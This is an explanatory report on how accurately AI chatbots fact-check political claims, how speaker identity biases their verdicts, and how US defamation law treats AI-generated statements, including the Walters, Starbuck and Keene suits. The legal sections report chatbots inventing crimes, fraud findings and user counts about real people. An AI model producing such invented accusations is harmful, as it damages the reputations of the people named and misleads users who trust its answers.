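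AI systems should probably leave party out of answers about individuals, explain the evidence when someone asks for a comparison, and never adjust a rating to even up the party totals. The developer should still track those totals. If the gap between parties changes suddenly after a model update, the cause is probably not a change in the politicians' behavior, and the developer should investigate it.

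## How accurately models check claims and whether the speaker sways them

A chatbot's rating of Senator X can't be more reliable than its verdicts on the senator's claims. Those verdicts need to be correct and stay the same when someone else makes the same claim.

### "@grok is this true?"

X users can tag Grok, or a bot run by the AI search company Perplexity, under any post and get a public reply. According to the news site Indicator, "@grok is this true?" was the most common message people sent Grok in its first six months on the platform.

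Thomas Renault, Mohsen Mosleh and David Rand, who also compared the parties' Community Notes, collected these requests for a working paper, *@Grok Is This True?*. The newest version, "Fact-checking using AI" (September 2026), counts 1,555,275 English-language requests to the two bots between February and September 2025. An earlier version counted 1,671,841, or 7.6 percent of all interactions with the bots. Morgan Wack and Patrick Warren give the newest version's main numbers in *Fact-check?*.

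*Asking Grok* (Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2026) found a higher share, with requests to verify something making up 17.8 percent of 169,137 exchanges with Grok in spring 2025. The study covered every language and used another model to sort the prompts by purpose, which may explain the difference. Most replies reached few people, so a wrong verdict from Grok usually misleads only a few readers at a time, though this happens in many separate conversations.

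Renault and his coauthors hired three professional fact-checkers to rate some of the posts. In the newest version, which has 188 posts, Grok-3's verdict matched a fact-checker's 57.9 percent of the time, and the fact-checkers matched one another 59.3 percent of the time, which puts Grok about level with a professional. These figures should replace those from the earlier version, which had 100 posts and found agreement of 54.5 percent for Grok, 57.7 percent for Perplexity and 64.0 percent among the fact-checkers. However, the earlier version also found that Grok did better through xAI's developer interface than as the bot that people use on X.

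Being "about level with a professional" is also a low standard. When two fact-checkers disagree about a post, Grok can match at most one of them, so the test can't distinguish a model that is often wrong from one that is right about the posts on which fact-checkers disagree. The bots don't agree much with each other either. In the earlier version, they gave the same verdict on 52.6 percent of the posts that both had rated, and on 13.6 percent one rated the post true and the other false. Glauser reports from the same research that the bots rated 21 to 28 percent of the posts that Community Notes had deemed misleading as true.

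Both bots were more likely to rate posts from Republican-leaning accounts inaccurate. Users of both parties also asked about Republicans' posts more often. Independent evidence points to a real difference in what the two sides share. But the bots could see who wrote each post, so these data can't show how much of the gap in ratings comes from the content of the posts and how much from the authors' names.

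In a survey experiment with 1,592 Americans, an AI fact-check changed the accuracy of people's beliefs about as much as professional fact-checks do in other studies. Responses split along party lines when the researchers disclosed that the check came from Grok, but not when they disclosed that it came from Perplexity. A related experiment, *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026), gave people short messages implying that ChatGPT was biased against their party. ChatGPT then corrected their beliefs 28 percent less than in a neutral control group. A developer whose ratings of politicians look partisan could therefore lose some influence on ordinary factual questions too.

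### Half of what people doubt is true, according to Grok

Wack and Warren studied a later sample, a random 10 percent of the posts from January and February 2026 that tagged Grok with phrases such as "is this true". Grok rated 19,042 of the questioned posts either true or false, and 51.4 percent of those were rated true. Of all the questioned posts that received an answer, Grok rated 40.0 percent true, 37.9 percent false and 20.0 percent mixed, and declined to judge the rest.

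The 51.4 percent figure is based on Grok's verdicts, so it is only as accurate as they are. Wack and Warren checked a sample of the posts with a Perplexity model. Among the posts it could resolve, its verdicts matched 84.2 percent of Grok's "true" verdicts and 79.8 percent of Grok's "false" ones. This makes it unlikely that Grok was simply agreeing with everything, though both models could make the same mistake.

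If the figure of roughly half is right, a record built from users' questions would look very different from PolitiFact's, where only about a tenth of rulings are True or Mostly True.

Grok's answers would also make a poor attributed record, because only 30.4 percent of them named a source or gave a link. Another 59.8 percent mentioned unnamed reports or searches, and 9.8 percent gave no evidence. The median answer took 59 seconds, which was enough time to find a source to cite.

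### Fifteen models and PolitiFact's six grades

*Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, by Matthew DeVerna and three colleagues, reports a more controlled test. They gave 15 models from OpenAI, Google, Meta and DeepSeek more than 6,000 claims that PolitiFact had checked, and asked for each claim's grade on PolitiFact's six-step scale.

They scored the answers with *macro F1*. For each grade, precision (P) is the share of the model's uses of that grade that are correct, and recall (R) is the share of the claims with that grade that the model finds. The two combine into a single number:

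F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Macro F1 is the average of a model's F1 scores on the six grades, so a model can't score well by getting only the common grades right. If PolitiFact had rated 30 percent of the claims False, a model that always answered "False" would score 0.46 on that grade and 0 on the other five, for an average of 0.08.

The standard models scored between about 0.1 and 0.3 when answering from memory. Reasoning through the problem before answering added 0.06 on average. Web search added 0.50 for GPT-4o and 0.35 for its smaller version, but it lowered the scores of Google's models, apparently because their searches rarely found anything useful.

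These scores are bad, but the test is harsh. A model that said "False" where PolitiFact said "Mostly False" got no credit, even though professional fact-checking organizations often disagree with each other about the middle grades.

Stanford's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* reports that models' scores rose by 233 percent on average when researchers gave them summaries of PolitiFact articles from a searchable database. GPT-4o's score rose from 0.27 to 0.90. The researchers concluded that models are limited by their access to information rather than by how they reason about it.

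The experiment doesn't establish that, because each summary ended with PolitiFact's verdict. The database returned the matching article among its first three results 96 percent of the time, so the model mostly had to recognize the right article and copy the verdict. Web search partly worked the same way, since GPT-4o's answers linked to the exact PolitiFact article in 46 percent of cases. This skill is useful for a chatbot that reports an attributed record, but the results are little evidence of how well a model would judge a state senator's remark that nobody has checked.

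DeVerna and colleagues also looked at which sites the GPT search models cited. They scored each site from −1 to +1 by whether Democrats or Republicans had shared it on Twitter. PolitiFact, the most cited, scored about −0.3, and the citations leaned left even without it. Nearly 99 percent of the citations went to sites that NewsGuard considers generally credible. The scores measure a site's audience rather than its accuracy, so the lean isn't evidence that the verdicts were wrong, but a Republican senator who saw the list could easily complain of bias.

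### Newer models

Those 15 models date from 2024 and early 2025. *From Leniency to Suspicion* (AlDahoul and Zaki, 2026) tested seven commercial models, including Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, on October 10, 2026. The models judged 800 PolitiFact claims as true or false, without web search or any information about the speaker. Their balanced accuracy, which averages the shares of true and false claims judged correctly so that guessing scores 0.5, ranged from 0.62 for GPT-5.4 mini to 0.79 for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

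The two weakest models, GPT-5.4 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, labeled about 70 percent of the true claims false. Their balanced accuracy implies that they also labeled more than 90 percent of the false claims false. They seem to treat almost any claim that someone sends to a fact-checker as false, so they would badly underrate a person who mostly tells the truth.

The test left out Half True and Mostly False claims, which makes it easier than the 15-model study. But the models had little or no time to reason and could not look anything up, so a chatbot with search should do better.

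*Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (ISD, 2026) tested chatbots on US election information and found 84 percent of Gemini 3.5 Flash's answers accurate, compared with 66 percent for Grok 4.3 and 64 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.6. *AI chatbots may be better than search engines* (Huo, 2026) reports that popular chatbots mostly debunked false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia, and did better than search engines.

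Lenz Research, a fact-checking company with an interest in the answer, compared GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3 Pro with and without search, and Perplexity's Sonar Pro on 1,000 user-submitted claims. The five were not unanimous on 672 of them, according to Particle.news' *Study Finds Top AI Models Disagree on Two‑Thirds of Real‑World Fact Checks*. There were four possible verdicts, and one dissenter was enough to count as disagreement. It is more worrying that some models were at least two steps apart on 343 claims.

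Models are still weak at checking breaking news. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) examined about 130,000 posts and found Grok inconsistent, especially about AI-generated footage. More recently, the British fact-checkers at Full Fact logged 39 major chatbot errors in five months of testing. Some chatbots corrected themselves days later, often citing Full Fact's articles. A model that rates a senator's statement on the day of the speech should therefore check it again a week later.

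Developers have already released successors to many of these models, which may do better.

### Changing only the speaker

The 15-model study gave each model the source of the claim as an aid. Some of the sources were "Viral image" and "Facebook posts", whose claims PolitiFact usually rates false. A model could rate those claims correctly from the source alone.

A *speaker effect* occurs when a model's verdict on a claim changes only because of who is said to have made it. Researchers look for one with a *matched pair*, two prompts that differ in only one feature, such as the speaker's party.

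AlDahoul and Zaki tested whether a poster's job changes how strongly a model leans toward rating a claim "False". They took PolitiFact claims with known verdicts and attached invented social media profiles that differed in the poster's job. One profile might belong to a line cook or a warehouse lead, and another to an accountant or a vice president at a logistics company.

To find out where such an effect comes from, they tested six model families before and after *post-training*, the stage that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. One family failed a validity check. In the other five, post-training made models more doubtful of posters with lower-status jobs only where developers had used Tülu-3, an openly published recipe. The change was +0.021 in Tülu-3 70B and +0.023 in OLMo-2 32B, each a little under one percentage point for a claim the model finds evenly balanced. Meta's own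 post-training started from the same raw model as Tülu-3 70B and produced no such change (−0.002), which is good evidence that the recipe is responsible.

AlDahoul and Zaki could read the poster's job from OLMo-2's internal activity almost perfectly both before and after post-training, but the job's effect on the model's answers changed. A lower-status job nudged the raw model slightly toward "true", but nudged it slightly toward "false" after the first stage of post-training, in which the model learns from example conversations. They searched the 866,138 training conversations and found no single source that explained the change.

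The practical effect is tiny, since the poster's job changed the verdict in only about 2 percent of pairs. In the raw model, those differences favored lower-status posters by a net 0.9 points, and after training they roughly canceled out. The trained model's final verdicts were therefore more even-handed than the raw model's, although its underlying probabilities had shifted toward suspicion. The estimated change for OLMo-2 also fell with each run of the main experiment, from +0.043 to +0.033 to +0.023.

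None of the seven commercial models doubted lower-status posters more. Six of them rated how likely each claim was to be false, from 0 to 100:

| Model | Lower-status minus higher-status poster | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | −0.14 | −0.42 to +0.14 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | −0.12 | −0.36 to +0.12 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.62 | −0.95 to −0.29 |
| GPT-5.5 | −0.71 | −1.45 to −0.01 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | −0.20 | −0.67 to +0.28 |
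| Gemini 3.8 Flash | +0.08 | −0.44 to +0.60 |

A negative number means the model was more lenient toward the line cook. After correction for testing seven models, only Haiku 4.5's leniency is statistically significant. AlDahoul and Zaki used a different measure, the probability GPT-4o gave to the word "False", and also found no added doubt.

The models did react to a bad record. When the profile mentioned two earlier posts that fact-checkers had rated false, the six models' ratings rose by between 1.3 and 7.0 points. This seldom changed the one-word verdicts of Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. AlDahoul and Zaki had invented the posters, so in this experiment the record had no connection to whether the claim was true, though the models had no way to detect that.

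### How audits go wrong

Earlier stages of the same project produced findings that turned out to be wrong, and AlDahoul and Zaki describe three pitfalls behind them.

One was rescaling, which meant multiplying the raw model's bias by the factor by which post-training had spread its answers apart. Answers spread because post-training makes a model better at separating true claims from false ones. Suppose the gap between lower- and higher-status posters goes from −0.039 to −0.028, a rise of 0.011. If the starting gap is first multiplied by 2.5, it becomes −0.098, and the rise becomes 0.07. Rescaling made one of their smaller models seem to have acquired a job bias, though the raw change on new claims was about zero.

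Another was drift, in which training changes how a model reacts to all sorts of details, including irrelevant ones. The poster's favorite color, shown as an emoji, shifted the results by up to 0.029, more than the job effect in Tülu-3 70B. A researcher who didn't also test colors and star signs could easily mistake this noise for prejudice.

The third was a test that didn't work on some models but still produced numbers that looked like biases. Of the 11 model families and sizes tested, five failed a basic check. Some could barely tell true claims from false ones, and one gave almost no probability to the words "True" and "False".

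### Gender, party and nationality

The drift problem casts doubt on some larger effects that other researchers have reported. Chalehchaleh, Farahbakhsh and Crespi (2026), in *Unequal Verdicts*, took 8,243 PolitiFact statements and changed only the gender in the speaker's job title, as in "Assemblyman" and "Assemblywoman". Across six models, this changed 6.5 to 23.6 percent of verdicts.

These changes in verdict may be random, because the models ran with their default settings, under which a model can give different answers to the same prompt. If a model answers "False" 85 percent of the time on a claim, two identical prompts will produce different verdicts about 26 percent of the time. The least stable model, Llama-3.2 3B, changed its verdict at about the same rate whichever two versions the researchers compared, as one would expect from random variation. The researchers needed to run the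 same prompt twice as a baseline.

The consistent differences were much smaller. Some models were slightly more skeptical of men and others of women, but the largest gap in error rates between male and female speakers was 2.81 percentage points. For GPT-4.1 Mini, the version with no gender got a different answer from the other two, which agreed with each other, on 7.4 percent of statements. This was more than twice as often as the male or female version differed from the other two. Random variation should affect all three versions equally, so mentioning gender at all seems to matter more for this model than which gender is mentioned.

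The effect of a speaker's party needs more testing. In a secondary analysis, AlDahoul and Zaki labeled some posters of nonpolitical claims "Proud Democrat" or "Proud Republican". Post-training moved Llama-3.1 70B and Tülu-3 70B toward more doubt of Republicans, and OLMo-2 32B toward more doubt of Democrats. The shift in Tülu-3 70B was 0.064, three times the effect of the poster's job on that model. AlDahoul and Zaki treat these results cautiously, partly because the effect might come from announcing any party. They also cite Vallejo Vera and Driggers (2025), who found that party cues change how models label text.

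The speaker's nationality may matter as well. AlDahoul and Zaki report that Germani and Spitale (2025) found that models' agreement with the same statement varied with the nationality of the person it was attributed to. Agreeing with an opinion isn't the same as judging a fact, but a user who asks about a foreign politician would have reason to worry that nationality affects the answer.

A model can also imitate other people's bias. *Sánchez, Feijóo, or Abascal?* (2026) had models play Spanish voters reading identical posts attributed to three party leaders. The simulated left-wing voters reacted worst to posts attributed to Santiago Abascal, of the radical right, and the right-wing ones to those attributed to Pedro Sánchez, the center-left leader. This bias was expected, since the study was simulating an audience, but it suggests that a chatbot that adapts to a user's politics could also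 adopt that user's view of a senator.

Such labels can sway people too. In *Label Over Logic?* (Nahar, Tripto and colleagues, 2026), 505 participants and three models judged how logical some online comments were. People rated comments with faulty reasoning at about 3.4 out of 5 when a label attributed them to a human, compared with 2.4 when there was no label. The ratings from GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 barely changed. The study deliberately used bland topics and didn't show politicians' names, so it doesn't establish that models judge politicians more fairly than people do.

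### When a speaker's record is evidence

A model can legitimately consider who is speaking when it checks a claim. Nobody can check "I've won awards on environmental protection" without knowing who "I" is. *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026) includes the instructions for one AI system that writes Community Notes. The system has to identify the author before it checks anything, partly so that it doesn't debunk a parody account's posts as if they were serious.

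A record of past errors can also be legitimate evidence, and Bayes' rule shows how much it should count:

odds after the evidence = odds before × strength of the evidence

The odds are the probability that the claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. The strength of the evidence is how many times more likely the evidence would be if the claim were true than if it were false.

Take Senator X again, wrong in 60 percent of claims about the budget and 5 percent of those about roads. The senator makes a new claim on each subject. Before looking anything up, the odds are 40/60, or 0.67, for the budget claim and 95/5, or 19, for the road claim. Then the model finds a local news story that supports the claim, which is four times likelier to exist if the claim is true. The odds become 2.67 and 76, or probabilities of 73 and 99 percent. An official document would be much stronger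 evidence, perhaps 200 times likelier to support a true claim than a false one:

| Probability that the claim is true | Budget | Roads |
|---|---|---|
| Before looking anything up | 40% | 95% |
| A news story supports it | 73% | 99% |
| An official document supports it | 99.3% | 99.97% |
| An official document contradicts it | 0.3% | 9% |

The senator's record makes a big difference when the model has found little evidence, but almost none once it has found the document. So a model that has looked up the budget should give nearly the same verdict whoever is speaking. If its verdict still depends heavily on the speaker's name, it is giving the record too much weight or the document too little.

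The starting figure also has to be right. It can't come from a fact-checker's totals, because a speaker who is wrong 5 percent of the time might have a record that is 57 percent false. Starting from 57 percent would cut the probability that the claim is true, after the news story, from 99 to 75 percent. But users tend to ask about claims they find suspicious, and Grok judged about half of the claims they asked about false. The right starting point for a claim that a user questions is probably between the speaker's overall error rate and the rate in the fact-checker's record, and nobody has measured it for an individual politician.

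Judging a claim by the speaker's job or accent is different, because neither shows what that speaker has got right or wrong. A job can matter when it bears on the claim, as a physician's does for a question about drug doses. Doubting a line cook's claim about slot machines because he is a line cook is prejudice unless someone has evidence that line cooks are worse informed about slot machines. Fricker observed that even slight doubt can decide a close case.

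Accurate statistics about a group are harder to dismiss. If members of one party do make more false claims, party membership is weak evidence of how truthful a politician is when nobody has checked that politician's claims. It adds very little once a model has a decent sample of the politician's own statements.

Even an accurate record becomes a problem if the model uses it to decide new verdicts and then adds those verdicts to the record. Say the model has checked 20 of the senator's budget claims and found 12 false. It then checks ten more and can't settle any of them. Because 60 percent of the earlier claims were false, "false" is the best guess for each new one, so the model marks all ten false. The record is now 22 false out of 30, or 73 percent, which makes the next unclear claim look even more likely to be false, although the senator hasn't become any less accurate.

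A developer can prevent this by keeping the two uses apart. Verdicts that count toward a rating should come from the evidence alone, with the name removed wherever the claim still makes sense without it, and claims that the evidence can't settle should stay unsettled. When a user asks about one of those, the model can mention the record and be open about what it is doing:

> I couldn't find a source for the senator's figure. In a random sample of 20 of the senator's budget claims, 12 were wrong, so I would wait for the official numbers before repeating this one.

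## Defamation and data protection law

Senator X could sue the developer for defamation if the count of 12 wrong budget claims is inaccurate. The outcome would be hard to predict because the AI libel suits so far concern invented crimes and misreported lawsuits, not ratings of truthfulness. The best guide is those suits together with older cases about a newspaper columnist, fact-checkers and a website that scored lawyers.

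### What a plaintiff has to prove

Defamation means damaging someone's reputation with a false statement. The details vary by state. In Delaware, a plaintiff has to show that a statement was defamatory, referred to the plaintiff, reached a third party who would understand it as defamatory, and caused injury (Adams, 2026, *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC*). One reader counts as a third party, so a chatbot's answer in a private conversation can be defamatory unless the only person who has read it is the person it describes.

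The plaintiff also has to show fault, and the degree required depends on who the plaintiff is. Since *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), public officials have had to prove *actual malice*, meaning that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. The term doesn't refer to spite. The Supreme Court later extended the rule to other public figures. A defendant is reckless only if they seriously doubted the statement, so merely failing to check it isn't enough. The plaintiff must prove actual malice by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than in most civil cases.

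Private people can win defamation cases more easily than public officials and public figures. Under *Gertz v. Robert Welch* (1974), states can require them to prove only negligence, meaning that the publisher wasn't reasonably careful. A brother-in-law is a private person and a senator is a public official. Many podcast hosts are *limited-purpose public figures*, who need to prove actual malice only for statements connected with the controversies they have joined.

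The Supreme Court case closest to a rating of a private person is probably *Dun & Bradstreet v. Greenmoss Builders* (1985). A credit-reporting company had falsely told five subscribers that a builder was bankrupt. The Court let the builder keep $350,000 in damages without proving actual malice, because the report didn't concern a public matter.

Those rules are settled, but it is much less clear whose state of mind counts when no human wrote the statement. According to Adams, a plaintiff suing an institution has to prove that the people responsible for the publication acted with actual malice. At a newspaper, that might be an editor who read the story before it ran, but nobody at an AI company reads a chatbot's answer before the user does.

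### When "liar" is a fact

In 1974 a fight broke out at a high school wrestling match in Ohio. The coach, Michael Milkovich, later testified about it. A local columnist then wrote that anyone who had been at the match knew in his heart that Milkovich had lied under oath. The newspaper defended the column as opinion.

The Supreme Court rejected that defense in *Milkovich v. Lorain Journal* (1990). It held that the Constitution has no separate exemption for anything a writer calls an opinion. "In my opinion John Jones is a liar" can do as much damage as "John Jones is a liar", and it implies that the writer knows facts to back it up. A jury could decide from the evidence whether Milkovich had lied under oath.

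The First Amendment still protects statements that nobody could prove false or that no reasonable reader would take as fact. The Court gave the example of an opinion that a mayor shows abysmal ignorance by accepting the teachings of Marx and Lenin. Courts also usually protect a harsh conclusion if the speaker states the facts behind it, since readers can then judge for themselves. But those facts have to be accurate and reasonably complete, or the conclusion may still imply something false.

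This makes the difference between accuracy and intent legally important. "The senator was wrong about the education bill" is mainly a statement about the bill. "The senator lied about the education bill" is an accusation about the senator's state of mind, the kind Milkovich sued over. "The senator isn't very truthful" is somewhere in between, and a court would look at the rest of the answer to decide what it meant.

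### Fact-check labels and numerical scores

Courts have mostly protected fact-checkers' labels. The television journalist John Stossel sued Meta and its fact-checking partners for labeling one of his videos about climate change "missing context" and another partly false. In *Stossel v. Meta* (2022), a federal court in California dismissed the suit and held that the labels were protected opinion. The court rejected Stossel's argument that anything presented as a fact-check must be a statement of fact.

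In *Owens v. Lead Stories*, the commentator Candace Owens sued over two fact-checks of her Facebook posts about Covid and flu deaths, one by USA Today and the other by Lead Stories, which used the banner "Hoax Alert". She claimed interference with her business rather than defamation, but the Delaware court applied the First Amendment limits that govern defamation claims. It dismissed the case in 2021 after finding no provably false statement of fact, and the state's supreme court affirmed.

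In *Browne v. Avvo* (2007), a federal court in Seattle also ruled for a website that scores lawyers out of ten. It held that nobody could prove such a score false, because the score depended on how the site chose to weigh experience, discipline and other factors.

These rulings help a developer that wants to publish ratings, but their reach is limited. The labels in the Stossel and Owens cases were attached to particular posts and came with articles explaining them, and Avvo's scores weren't about honesty. A court that accepts "partly false" as an opinion about a video could still treat "this senator repeats figures after being corrected" as a statement of fact about the senator.

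### Walters v. OpenAI

Frederick Riehl, a journalist, asked ChatGPT to summarize a lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group whose board he sat on. ChatGPT answered that the radio host Mark Walters was accused of embezzling from the foundation. Walters wasn't a party to the lawsuit, and nobody had accused him of embezzlement.

On May 19, 2025, Georgia judge Tracie Cason ruled for OpenAI without a trial. She gave three independent reasons, according to the law firm Haynes Boone's *Defamation in the AI Age*. The first was that the answer wasn't defamatory. Under Georgia law, a statement can be defamatory only if a reader could reasonably take it as describing "actual facts", as Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI LLC* (2025) explains. Riehl knew that ChatGPT made things up and had seen its warnings. He also knew that its training data ended before the lawsuit began,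 and within 90 minutes he had worked out that the accusation was false.

The second reason was lack of fault. *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, on Eric Goldman's blog, quotes the ruling at length. Cason classified Walters as a public figure, partly because Walters claimed 1.2 million listeners for each 15-minute segment of his show, and found no actual malice. OpenAI's expert had called its efforts to prevent such errors industry-leading, and Walters hadn't rebutted this. Walters couldn't show negligence either. Cason refused to treat releasing a product known to make mistakes as negligent in itself, because OpenAI would then be liable for every error, however careful it had been.

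The third reason was that Walters conceded he hadn't suffered any actual damages. He had also never asked OpenAI for a retraction, which ruled out punitive damages.

Goldman, a law professor, thinks the case was so weak that other courts can learn little from it. That seems right, because Cason decided only what a skeptical board member of the foundation could reasonably believe. She did not decide what would happen if a trusting user read the same answer and fired someone because of it. Goldman also points out that judging negligence by industry practice is awkward when a company as large as OpenAI helps set that practice.

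### Starbuck v. Google

Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, is suing Google over 22 outputs that its AI tools produced between August 14 and October 17, 2025. They included claims that women had accused him of sexual assault, that he had taken part in the January 6 riot, that he had a criminal record and that he had shot a man in the leg. They also included an accusation of dishonesty, that he had falsely claimed to have served in the military. Google does not contend that any of them is true.

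Starbuck's defamation suit against Google is about 22 AI outputs that came after he complained about Bard, the predecessor of Google's Gemini, in 2023. The Bard answers are only background evidence, though Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) describes the suit as being about Bard.

On July 24, 2026, Judge Meghan Adams of the Delaware Superior Court refused to dismiss the case. Google had argued that Starbuck hadn't adequately alleged publication, actual malice or damages. At this stage, a Delaware plaintiff only has to describe a case that could possibly succeed. Volokh and Bambauer call the state's rules unusually permissive in *Can AI Libel You?*

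Starbuck relied partly on two "admissions" by the AI: that it had given false statements about him to 2,843,917 users, and that Google had deliberately engineered it to damage people its executives disagreed with. Google objected that Starbuck couldn't accuse its AI of habitually making false statements and then rely on what it said. Adams allowed both allegations because they might be true. The AI's statements are poor evidence, since a chatbot can invent a user count as easily as a criminal record, and the allegations may not survive discovery, when each side has to hand over documents and answer questions.

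Starbuck's warnings to Google are a better argument. Google's legal department received letters from him on July 31 and August 12, 2025, before any of the 22 outputs. Adams hadn't seen the letters, but reasoned that they might have identified the same false statements and reached the people responsible, who then did nothing.

The ruling leaves almost every other question open. Starbuck still has to prove that other people received the statements and that particular people at Google knew the statements were false or recklessly ignored whether they were. Google agreed, for this motion only, to assume that AI output can be defamatory.

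### Keene v. Google and the newer suits

James Keene went to prison in the 1990s and later helped the FBI, a story dramatized in the Apple TV series *Black Bird*. In May 2025, Google's AI Overviews, the generated summaries above its search results, stated that he was serving a life sentence without parole "according to Wikipedia". Keene says the Wikipedia article did not say this. Another Overview said he was serving a life sentence for murdering three women. Google's system may have confused him with the suspected serial killer whose trust he was sent to gain.

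In September 2026 Judge Thomas Durkin, of the federal court in Chicago, let part of Keene's defamation suit against Google proceed. *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) reports that Durkin treated Keene as a limited public figure who must prove actual malice. Google had pointed to a disclaimer that its AI "may include mistakes", but Durkin found that the parties disputed whether the disclaimer had appeared. The article comes from Bot Mutiny, a small site that covers AI lawsuits, so these details deserve some caution.

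Keene's amended complaint of October 14 adds newer outputs. One from June 2026 again described him as serving a life sentence, and one from September 27 called him a "former drug-dealing kingpin". He says that he first complained on May 27, 2025, that Google privately apologized, and that the false statements continued for seventeen months. Google had not responded to the amended complaint when Bot Mutiny reported on it. No court has ruled on whether Google acted with actual malice.

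Two other suits are even closer to the problem of an attributed record. Sergii Grybniak settled with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which had accused him of fraud over a sale of crypto tokens. A court had found that he broke the registration rules but had not decided the fraud allegations, and he settled without admitting them. Grok answered that he had committed securities fraud according to the SEC "and a federal court ruling". He has sued xAI over that answer and Google over a similar one. *Two New Large Libel Models Lawsuits* (2026), on The Volokh Conspiracy, a law professors' blog, describes the part about the SEC as quite true and the part about the court as apparently wrong. A chatbot that turns PolitiFact's "Half True" into "false" makes the same kind of mistake.

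Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, has brought the suit against Google that could do most to test damages. It told Google that it had lost $24.7 million in 2024 because of false AI output about the company. A company that can point to lost customers has the evidence Walters lacked. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026) reports that in January a federal judge ruled on a procedural question, finding that Google had moved the case out of state court too late.

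When Starbuck sued in October 2025, no US court had awarded damages for defamation by a chatbot, according to PPC Land's *Activist sues Google over AI-generated false claims in second tech lawsuit*, which cites The Wall Street Journal. None of the later rulings described here awarded damages either. The law firm Quinn Emanuel's *Defamation in the AI Era* concluded that early results favored developers, but two judges have since let suits against Google proceed.

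### Disclaimers and complaints

OpenAI's defense in *Walters* relied heavily on its warnings. Its terms of use, as quoted by the think tank AEI, told people not to treat output as a "sole source of truth". In Keene's case, Google similarly told the judge in January that the disclaimers meant ordinary users wouldn't believe AI Overviews conveyed facts (Mealey's, *Google*, 2026).

If every court accepted that argument, there would be no AI libel cases left. Eugene Volokh, a law professor who writes about these suits, disagrees. Reason's *Large Libel Models* includes a headline saying that communications can be defamatory "even if readers realize there's a considerable risk of error". People often act on uncertain information. For example, an employer choosing between two otherwise equal candidates might reject the one who has a 20 percent chance of being an embezzler.

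States also differ on whether the reader has to believe the statement. In Georgia, the fact that Riehl didn't believe ChatGPT counted against Walters. Adams noted that Delaware doesn't require belief. Adams also declined to consider Google's disclaimers until there was evidence of what they contained and who saw them.

A disclaimer is especially hard to rely on for truthfulness ratings, because a developer that advertises a rating as a careful measurement can't easily argue in court that no sensible person would have believed it. A specific caveat, such as "this is based on 20 claims, and two are disputed", is more useful because it helps the reader as well as the defendant.

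A complaint about a falsehood can weaken a company's defense. Before anyone complains, the company can usually argue that nobody there knew about it. Afterward, as The Volokh Conspiracy (2025) observes about Starbuck's allegations, continuing to publish the falsehood might show actual malice by Google itself, whatever one thinks of the AI's state of mind. No court has yet decided how much an AI company must do after a complaint. Correcting a model is harder than deleting a sentence from a website, because the model can produce the same falsehood again in different words. Still, a developer that keeps rating a senator on a ruling it knows doesn't exist is in a much worse position than one that didn't know.

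### Does Section 230 cover generated text?

Section 230, a federal law from 1996, stops courts from treating a website as the "publisher or speaker" of information that someone else provided. If a user defames someone on Facebook, the user is responsible and Meta isn't, as Reason explains. A company loses this protection for content it helped create.

Volokh and Bambauer think Section 230 doesn't protect AI-generated text such as "I'd give the senator about 4 out of 10", because nobody outside the developer wrote it. Krista Baughman agrees in *Defamation by chatbot* (Baughman, 2026), though she is Starbuck's lawyer and so has an interest in that conclusion. The law firm Crowell & Moring argues in *The Pipe, Not the Posts* that the protection does extend to generative AI. It relies partly on *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), in which the Supreme Court described recommendation algorithms as passive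 and indifferent to content. But that case interpreted an anti-terrorism law, and recommending a post is quite different from writing one.

*Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (2026), also on Eric Goldman's blog, describes two rulings from March 2026 that are consistent with that distinction. Both cases concerned ads on Meta's platforms. In *Bouck*, the court rejected the Section 230 defense because Meta's AI had allegedly contributed to the wording of the ads. It later dismissed the case under securities law. In *Suddeth*, the court accepted the defense because the plaintiffs had focused on how Meta's algorithms spread the ads.

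Munger, Tolles & Olson's *Jonathan Blavin and Andrew Nguyen Author Article on Section 230* (2026) describes courts as increasingly reluctant to apply Section 230 to generative AI, at least when deciding whether to dismiss a case. Google's arguments in the *Starbuck* ruling didn't include Section 230, so that case hasn't tested it. The question is open, but a developer would be unwise to rely on Section 230. The developer's argument would be strongest for word-for-word quotations from a fact-checker. A summary of twenty fact-checkers' rulings is harder to describe as someone else's information, and an overall score is harder still.

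### Six answers, ranked by legal risk

No court has considered anything quite like the sample answers about Senator X, so ranking them takes some judgment. Three more answers, all invented, make the comparison more useful. The first cites a fact-check that never happened:

> In June 2025 PolitiFact rated Senator X's claim about veterans' hospitals "Pants on Fire" and found that the senator had made up the numbers.

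The second is a bare score:

> Senator X's truthfulness score is 23 out of 100.

The third applies the earlier person rating to a private person:

> I'd give your brother-in-law about 4 out of 10 for truthfulness. He exaggerates a lot and has repeated false claims after being corrected.

Under US law, the order from most to least exposed is probably:

| Rank | Answer | Why |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Invented fact-check of the senator | Provably false, and accuses the senator of making up numbers |
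| 2 | Rating of the brother-in-law | He need only prove negligence, and may not have to prove damages |
| 3 | Rating of the senator with reasons | Contains factual claims, but the senator must prove actual malice |
| 4 | Bare score for the senator | Hard to prove false, but may imply facts it doesn't disclose |
| 5 | Attributed record | Safe if accurate, but a misreported ruling is a false statement |
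| 6 | Claim verdicts only | Says little about the senator's character |

The top two cases in the table could easily trade places. Until somebody tells the developer about the invented fact-check, the senator would probably lose for lack of actual malice, as Walters did. The invented fact-check still comes first because the developer couldn't argue that the statement was true or an opinion, and a senator's staff are likely to complain quickly. An invented finding of dishonesty about the brother-in-law would be riskier than anything in the table.

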